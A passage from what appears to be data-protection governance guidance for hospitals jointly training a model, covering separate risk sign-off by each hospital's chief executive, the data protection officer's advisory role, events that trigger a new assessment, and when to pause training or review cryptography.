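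Each hospital's chief executive signs separately because the risks differ between hospitals. A's patients would suffer little harm if someone learned that they once had an X-ray, so A's management should not decide what E's patients can tolerate. The data protection officer advises and monitors but should not accept the risk on the hospital's behalf, because they would then be supervising their own decision.

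The following events should trigger a new assessment:

- a change to the model, training settings, noise, software version or hosting
- a hospital joining, leaving or merging with another member
- a new patient group, or a new use or recipient for the model
- a published attack that succeeds against a similar model or the chosen TEE
- a failed model check, an unexplained login or a suspected leak
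- a change to the legal definition of personal data, or new guidance on model updates

The hospitals should stop training while they investigate a failed check or a suspected leak. If they are planning a change, they can keep using the approved version until they finish the assessment. They should also review the system if a weakness is discovered in widely used cryptography, especially if the masks depend on public keys. Even if they exchange keys in person, they would still need to check the encrypted connections, signatures and attestation that protect the rest of the system.
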